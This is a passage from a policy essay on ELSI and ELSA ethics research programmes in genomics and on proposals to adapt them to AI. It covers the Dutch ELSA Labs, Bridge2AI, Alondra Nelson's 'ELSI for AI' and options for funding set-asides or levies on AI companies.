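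The two lists of features overlap enough to make a merger possible, and the warning about waste is sensible. But Ryan and Blok compared concepts, mainly from two well-known accounts, and did not test a combined approach on a project. They also repeat the view that ELSA was mostly about preventing harm, which Zwart and colleagues had rejected nine years earlier. A merger would not settle the disagreement over industry either. Ryan and Blok want companies involved because companies can turn ethical findings into products, though they admit that this invites accusations of whitewashing.

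### One genetic test under three approaches

In 1996, researchers identified a gene linked to hereditary hemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. This made a predictive test possible. The table compares, in simplified form, how each approach would deal with such a test.

| Approach | When the questions start | Who asks them | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELSI | Once a test is in prospect | Scholars with their own grants | Could an insurer use a result against a healthy person? |
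| ELSA | While scientists are designing the test | Scholars working with the laboratory, patients and doctors | Which results would patients want, and which should the test leave out? |
| RRI | When a funder is choosing its aims | Researchers, funders, companies and the public | Would the money do more good if it went to treatment? |

An ELSI study of a genetic test might lead to a law on insurance, while ELSA work might change the test itself. Under RRI, the participants could decide not to develop the test at all, if the funder was willing to listen. In practice the approaches overlap, and a good ELSI grantee could ask how to regulate a test, how to design it, or whether to develop it.

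### Embedded ethics

In the United States, the hemochromatosis study became an early model of embedded ethics, in which ethicists or social scientists join a scientific team. They stay with the team throughout the study, unlike grantees with separate projects or consultants who advise on request, so they have a chance to influence the research before it is finished.

In 1997 the ELSI programme and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention convened a panel of experts, who agreed unanimously that it was too soon to screen the whole population. They did not know how common the disorder was or how reliably the gene predicted illness, and they feared discrimination by employers and insurers. NIH then paid for a $30 million screening study, which ran from 2000 to 2006 and had an ELSI component from the start.

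Karabin and colleagues show how little room this left researchers. NIH's call for proposals set the ELSI questions, which covered whether people accepted screening, whether they had faced discrimination and how the results affected their families. It also specified the method, mostly questionnaires, and when researchers could use them. The survey left out people who had refused screening and the question of whether the screening study should go ahead.

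The work still had an effect. After the study, guideline writers advised against screening the general population because the health benefits were uncertain and concerns about cost, insurance and psychological harm remained. This was the kind of clear "no" that Winner said was rare, although it concerned the use of an existing test.

The surveys also give some support to the complaint that harms were exaggerated, since participants reported none of the genetic discrimination the 1997 panel had feared. But the people most worried about discrimination had good reason to refuse screening, and the surveys would have missed them. The study's scientists took the answers as support for wider clinical use of genetics.

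The cystic fibrosis studies of 1991 also joined ethical questions to clinical research at several sites. But the ELSI programme had helped to start them, after other NIH institutes failed to fund such work, and the ethical questions were their main purpose. Both projects put ethics researchers close to the clinic, but those in the cystic fibrosis studies had much more control over the questions. This control seems to have mattered more than how early the researchers joined.

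The same history supports the reply that good ELSI and ELSA work never only studied the consequences of finished research. Around 2010, some British social scientists working with synthetic biologists, who design new organisms, called for a "post-ELSI" approach. They were tired of being cast as "joyless, humourless 'nay sayers'" and wanted to collaborate with scientists as partners. Myskja and colleagues answer that ELSI researchers had experimented with such collaboration from the beginning, and that the field had grown by adding new methods to the old ones. The cystic fibrosis studies support their answer. It is a weaker defence of the typical grant, since a programme can include a few collaborative projects and still mostly fund studies of consequences.

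Starting earlier also does not remove some limits of collaboration. Dolan and colleagues list time pressure, gaps in knowledge on both sides and unequal power between ethicists and scientists. Karabin and colleagues add that embedded researchers now have two jobs that can conflict: they help genomic medicine reach patients, and they are supposed to raise wider objections to it, though they have little authority to act on those objections.

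NHGRI nevertheless often requires its large collaborative projects to include an embedded ELSI team. In 2015 Erik Fisher and others mapped the ways of bringing social scientists into technical research and called for theories that could explain and improve them. Almost a decade later, Karabin and colleagues still found little systematic work on how the embedded model arose or how well it worked.

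## Using the model for artificial intelligence

The Netherlands has adapted ELSA research to AI by setting up ELSA Labs. Each lab is a consortium of researchers, companies, public bodies and citizens that studies AI in one field of use, such as health care, policing or farming. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC), an alliance of companies, government bodies and universities, developed the idea in 2021. Its paper *Elsa labs for Human Centric Innovation in AI* traces the labs back to the Human Genome Project and repeats two warnings from the history since then, that ELSA work had too often been an add-on to programmes that others had already designed, and that ELSA researchers risked becoming the "handmaidens" of new technologies.

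### A lab in Amsterdam

The AI, Media & Democracy Lab studies how AI affects the role of news and other media in a democracy. The University of Amsterdam leads it, together with a university of applied sciences and the national research institute for mathematics and computer science. The lab has a grant of €2.1 million, according to the University of Amsterdam's *AI, Media & Democracy Lab receives more than 2 million euros* (2022). Its media partners include the broadcasters RTL and NPO and the newspaper publisher DPG Media, according to a reprint of the announcement in India Education Diary.

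According to the 2024 edition of NL AIC's *Magazine ELSA Labs*, the lab surveyed citizens about AI in journalism and held workshops to find out what media companies needed. The lab is also building a sandbox, a test environment where researchers and media staff can try out new tools, especially systems that recommend content.

Two of its researchers, Hannes Cools and Anna Schjøtt Hansen, went to the BBC to study how staff made decisions about AI and how open they were about using it. They observed and interviewed staff and ran three workshops where staff discussed the early findings and helped develop solutions. The researchers found a lack of clarity and unequal power over decisions. They wrote two internal reports and, in April 2024, presented them to the staff involved. The workshops gave staff a chance to reflect on their work, but NL AIC gives no example of an AI system that the BBC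 changed as a result.

Another researcher, Karthikeya Venkatraj, is designing notices that tell people when they are dealing with AI. Venkatraj held focus groups to learn what citizens wanted to know, and uses the answers in design sessions with media companies. This project has a clearer route to practical use than the BBC study because the EU's AI Act requires media companies to provide such notices in some cases.

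The lab started in 2022, and ChatGPT came out in its first year. The researchers quickly turned to generative AI and analysed the guidelines that media organisations around the world were writing for it. Their flexible agenda served them well, but they were reacting to a technology that had already been released. ELSA researchers are supposed to work close to a technology and anticipate its effects, but the technology that mattered most to this lab came from a company outside the consortium.

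### How many labs have money

The Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded the first five labs after an independent committee assessed the proposals. NWO's *More than 10 million euros for Human-centred AI-research in ELSA Labs* (2022) puts the total at more than €10.9 million. Each lab received about €2.1 million for five years, according to Leiden University, which takes part in the labs on defence and public safety.

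Later counts of the labs are much higher. The coalition listed 25 in 2024. Ryan and Blok (2025), in *What's Economics Got to Do with It?*, describe an investment in 30 labs, each with €2.2 million and about 20 researchers, and expect the labs to employ roughly 600 researchers by 2027. Thirty grants of that size would total €66 million, but the first call awarded €10.9 million and the second had a budget of about €8 million.

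The higher counts seem to mix labs that have an NWO grant with labs that the coalition only endorses. The coalition (NL AIC) gives labs a label but states that it has no role in NWO's funding decisions. The lab on Value Alignment in Medical AI, for example, was already on the coalition's list in 2024, before it received its NWO grant. EWUU (2026), an alliance of universities that had given the project seed money, announced the grant in January 2026.

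NWO has funded at least nine labs. Five were in the first round, and Radboud University's *NWO grants for research into ethical AI in healthcare* describes four more from a later call. Some of the other labs may have money from elsewhere. Some later grants are larger than the first five. For example, a lab on energy received €3.7 million, according to the University of Twente's *AI4ES project awarded National Growth Fund Grant to advance responsible AI*. But the first five grants run out in about 2027, and no law reserves a share of the Dutch AI budget for the labs in the way that American law reserves a share of the genome research budget for ELSI.

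### Whose questions the labs answer

The first five labs took their questions from public bodies. The second call used money from the National Growth Fund, which exists to stimulate the economy. According to Holland High Tech, at least half of the labs in that call had to work on questions from companies developing AI for the market.

One lab funded under this programme focuses on manufacturing and has thirteen industrial partners and €2.4 million. The University of Groningen's *NWO will fund ELSA Lab for Technical Industry led by UG researchers* (2025) defines the problem the lab addresses as "the slow adoption of AI" in Dutch factories, and attributes this to complex ethical, legal and social considerations. Factories may have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. A lab that starts from this definition could still discover those reasons, but it would then have to conclude that its brief was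 partly wrong. This looks a lot like the handmaiden problem that the coalition had warned about.

Researchers in the labs have noticed the danger too. Twenty-eight of them, from six labs, compared their experiences at workshops in Wageningen in June 2024. They worried that unchallenged differences in power could lead to ethics washing, in which an organisation uses ethical work to look responsible without changing much. They also thought the labs focused too narrowly on single applications, such as privacy in one decision-support system, and needed to examine larger issues, such as the market power of big technology companies.

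Ryan and Blok think the labs lack a clear way of dealing with economic interests. Blok helps run the food lab, so the criticism comes partly from within. Their search of the ELSA literature found only 16 relevant papers, ten of which did not mention economics. But when they and colleagues held workshops on AI with 32 professionals, economics was the most discussed subject, although the hosts had not raised it. Ryan and Blok want labs to study costs and profits, include economists and involve companies. They reject making economics a fourth pillar beside ethics, law and society, because ELSA exists to give weight to concerns that science and business had neglected.

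Ryan and Blok also argue that ELSA work can be good for business. Their example is Zillow, an American property company that used AI to set prices when it bought homes for resale. The AI misjudged the market, and Zillow lost $10 billion in market value and laid off a quarter of its staff. They suggest that early attention to transparency might have revealed the fault.

Zillow is too easy a case, since the company had a financial reason to want accurate prices. Ryan and Blok mention harder ones, such as a social media platform that keeps a divisive algorithm because it is profitable, or a company that sells customers' data illegally because the profit is larger than the likely fine. A lab can't solve these by showing the company that ethical conduct is profitable. Somebody outside the company needs the power to stop it, and a research consortium doesn't have that power.

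### Bridge2AI and BRAID

In the United States, NIH has included ethicists in producing medical data for AI. Its Bridge2AI programme began in 2022 and is developing four large datasets for training future models. According to *Ethical sourcing in the context of health data supply chain management*, one dataset is based on human cell lines, another contains intensive-care records with patients' identities removed, and the other two collect newer types of data from volunteers. *The Ethical and Societal Considerations for the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* reports that NIH expected doctors, computer scientists and ethicists to consider ethical issues together throughout each project.

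Bridge2AI therefore applies embedded ethics early. Decisions about whose data to collect, and what to ask those people to consent to, affect every model later trained on the data. The ethicists have much less influence over what those models are used for.

Researchers supporting the programme's ELSI team surveyed biomedical professionals about synthetic data, which imitates real records, and about software checklists for ethical problems. In *Synthetic data and ELSI-focused computational checklists*, they conclude that to get beyond "surface-level observations", the field also needs ethnographic work, in which researchers watch what people do. The questionnaires in the NIH hemochromatosis study had a similar weakness.

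Britain's BRAID programme (Bridging Responsible AI Divides) brings arts and humanities scholars into work on AI. It has links with the Dutch labs, and in September 2023 it organised an event connected with the Amsterdam lab's research at the BBC. The Arts and Humanities Research Council funds BRAID from a humanities budget. This gives AI funders less influence over the scholars than they would have under the ELSI model, but the budget does not automatically grow when spending on AI grows.

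### The case for copying the genome project

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who was acting head of the White House science office under President Biden, proposed "an ELSI for AI" in *Science* in 2025. She pointed to harm that AI had already done, including wrongful arrests based on facial recognition and bad advice from therapy chatbots. Brigitte Nerlich, who studies how people talk about science, sets out the proposal's four principles in Making Science Public's *Participation at the core*: ethical research should be part of AI development, this research should have lasting funding, communities should take part, and researchers should gather rigorous evidence.

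In an Oxford interview, Nelson and Green's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), Nelson connected the proposal to a wider idea, "thick alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what people want in keeping with human values. Nelson thinks they usually treat it too narrowly, as a technical matter. A chatbot can pass its safety tests and still harm a lonely teenager who uses it as a companion. Under thick alignment, developers would work with social scientists and the public from the start, and would expect people to use a chatbot for therapy and friendship.

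Nelson's main evidence that ELSI works is the reaction to human embryo editing. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Nelson accepts that ELSI research did not prevent this, but she argues that years of ethical discussion allowed scientists around the world to condemn his work almost at once. By contrast, when a young person dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, people still argue over whether the chatbot was to blame.

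The earlier discussion probably did help, though ELSI deserves only part of the credit. Scientific academies had debated embryo editing at an international summit in 2015, and its organisers had declared clinical use irresponsible until certain conditions were met. He Jiankui had plainly crossed a line that scientists had drawn. In the chatbot cases, people can recognise that the death is terrible without an ethics programme. They disagree largely about whether the chatbot caused it, and prior debate about values can't settle that. Studies of how chatbots affect vulnerable users might, so these cases support Nelson's call for evidence more than they support her comparison with embryo editing.

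Nelson wants regulation but doubts that the United States will pass it, so she tries to persuade companies to take part by appealing to their interest in their brands and in public trust. She argues that companies will struggle to sell AI if half the population distrusts it, and adds that some companies privately want common rules so that they don't have to compete by cutting corners. Consumer pressure may work for a chatbot that people can stop using, but it is much weaker when a bank or hospital has built AI into a service. Nelson acknowledges that people often have no choice about such uses.

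In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Lilian Coral draws a different lesson from the genome project, arguing that governments should build AI themselves through an international project with universities, national laboratories and companies. The project would produce an open language model for public institutions. Coral's precedent is the Bermuda agreement, under which genome scientists released DNA sequences publicly within 24 hours. Congress spent $3.8 billion on the genome project from 1988 to 2003, and Coral cites an estimate that the spending generated $796 billion in economic activity.

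Coral describes the ELSI share as "up to 5 percent", though the law makes 5 percent the minimum. The economic estimate, even if it is right, is an argument for public science and is little evidence of whether ELSI research was useful. But Coral's plan does solve a problem that Nelson's leaves open, because if Congress pays for an AI project, it can reserve part of the money for ethics, as it did for genomics. That money would come only from the public project. Celera, the company that competed with the government to sequence the genome, did not have to match the set-aside, and neither would private AI developers.

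### Why AI is harder

Most AI research now happens in companies, which changes what an ELSI programme can do. Over about twenty years, the programmes for genomics, nanotechnology and RRI had developed independent funding and ways to involve the public. AI research has partly moved back towards industry-led self-regulation. Companies write their own ethical principles and decide how much influence outsiders have. OpenAI, for example, funded teams to design ways for the public to contribute to decisions about its AI, but the company decides what to do with the results.

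The shift is not complete, at least in Europe. The AI Act imposes legal duties, and an independent committee chose the first Dutch labs. But the second Dutch call gave companies a larger role, which shows how easily public funding can go in the same direction.

Nerlich is sympathetic to Nelson's proposal but sees three obstacles, including private control and speed. The ELSI programme's cystic fibrosis studies took about six years to influence practice, which was soon enough because the test had not yet become routine. The Amsterdam lab had to revise its agenda in its first year. Smaller grants and standing teams could help researchers respond faster, but an AI company can still release a new model before a typical funder finishes reviewing proposals about the previous one.

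The other obstacle Nerlich identifies is mathematics, which is harder to picture than DNA as a code or gene editing as snipping. Developers train a language model by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors on a chosen measure. The choice of measure can involve values. For example, a developer might aim for equal accuracy across ethnic groups instead of the highest accuracy overall. Nerlich observes that public participation mostly concerns how to use AI and what its interface should be like, while technical staff make the mathematical choices.

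This obstacle seems easier to overcome than private control. A patient does not need to understand gradient descent to say whether missing a tumour is worse than a false alarm, and developers can turn the answer into a measure. Nerlich mentions projects in which patients have helped design algorithms. But even a patient who understood all the mathematics would have no say over a company's model unless the company agreed.

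### Five percent of whose budget?

The genome set-aside was a share of a public budget, and the same formula would raise little money from public AI research. ROBUST, a Dutch programme setting up 17 labs run jointly with companies, has a total budget of €87.3 million, including industry contributions, according to India Education Diary's *Eindhoven University of Technology receives additional grant for ROBUST AI program*. Five percent of that is about €4.4 million, enough for two ELSA Labs.

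A leading AI company spends far more. The table uses a cautious round figure of $10 billion a year and compares it with ROBUST and with a public AI project on the scale of the genome project.

| Source of the money | Budget | 5 percent | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBUST | €87.3 million in total | €4.4 million | Its funders |
| A public AI project as large as the genome project | $3.8 billion in total | $190 million | Congress |
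| One company | $10 billion a year | $500 million a year | A legislature, or the company itself |

The company's share would be about 21 times what NHGRI spent on ELSI research in 2023. If each lab cost as much as the first Dutch labs, the money would pay for roughly a thousand labs with some 20,000 researchers, and there are surely not enough qualified people to staff them. A quarter of one percent would yield $25 million a year, slightly more than the whole American ELSI programme received. A company set-aside could therefore be far below 5 percent, and the rate matters less than who can collect the money and who decides how to spend it.

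A research funder can attach conditions to its own grants, but it has no claim on a company's revenue. A company that funds the research voluntarily can stop paying or steer researchers away from awkward subjects. In 1996 Francis Collins vetoed a project of the ELSI working group, even though he ran a public agency and answered to Congress. A company's managers would face fewer constraints. They would have little reason to fund a study of whether they should build their next model at all, a type of question that even the genome programme left out.

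A legislature could instead impose a levy on AI companies and give the proceeds to a research council. Scholars would propose the topics and independent reviewers would judge them, much as they do at NIH. The US Congress has the power to tax American companies this way, while a smaller country could tax only the business they do within its borders. The legislature would also have to give researchers a right of access to technical information about the companies' systems. Researchers in the Dutch labs complain that they often lack the technical detail they need to analyse a system, even though their partners have agreed to cooperate.
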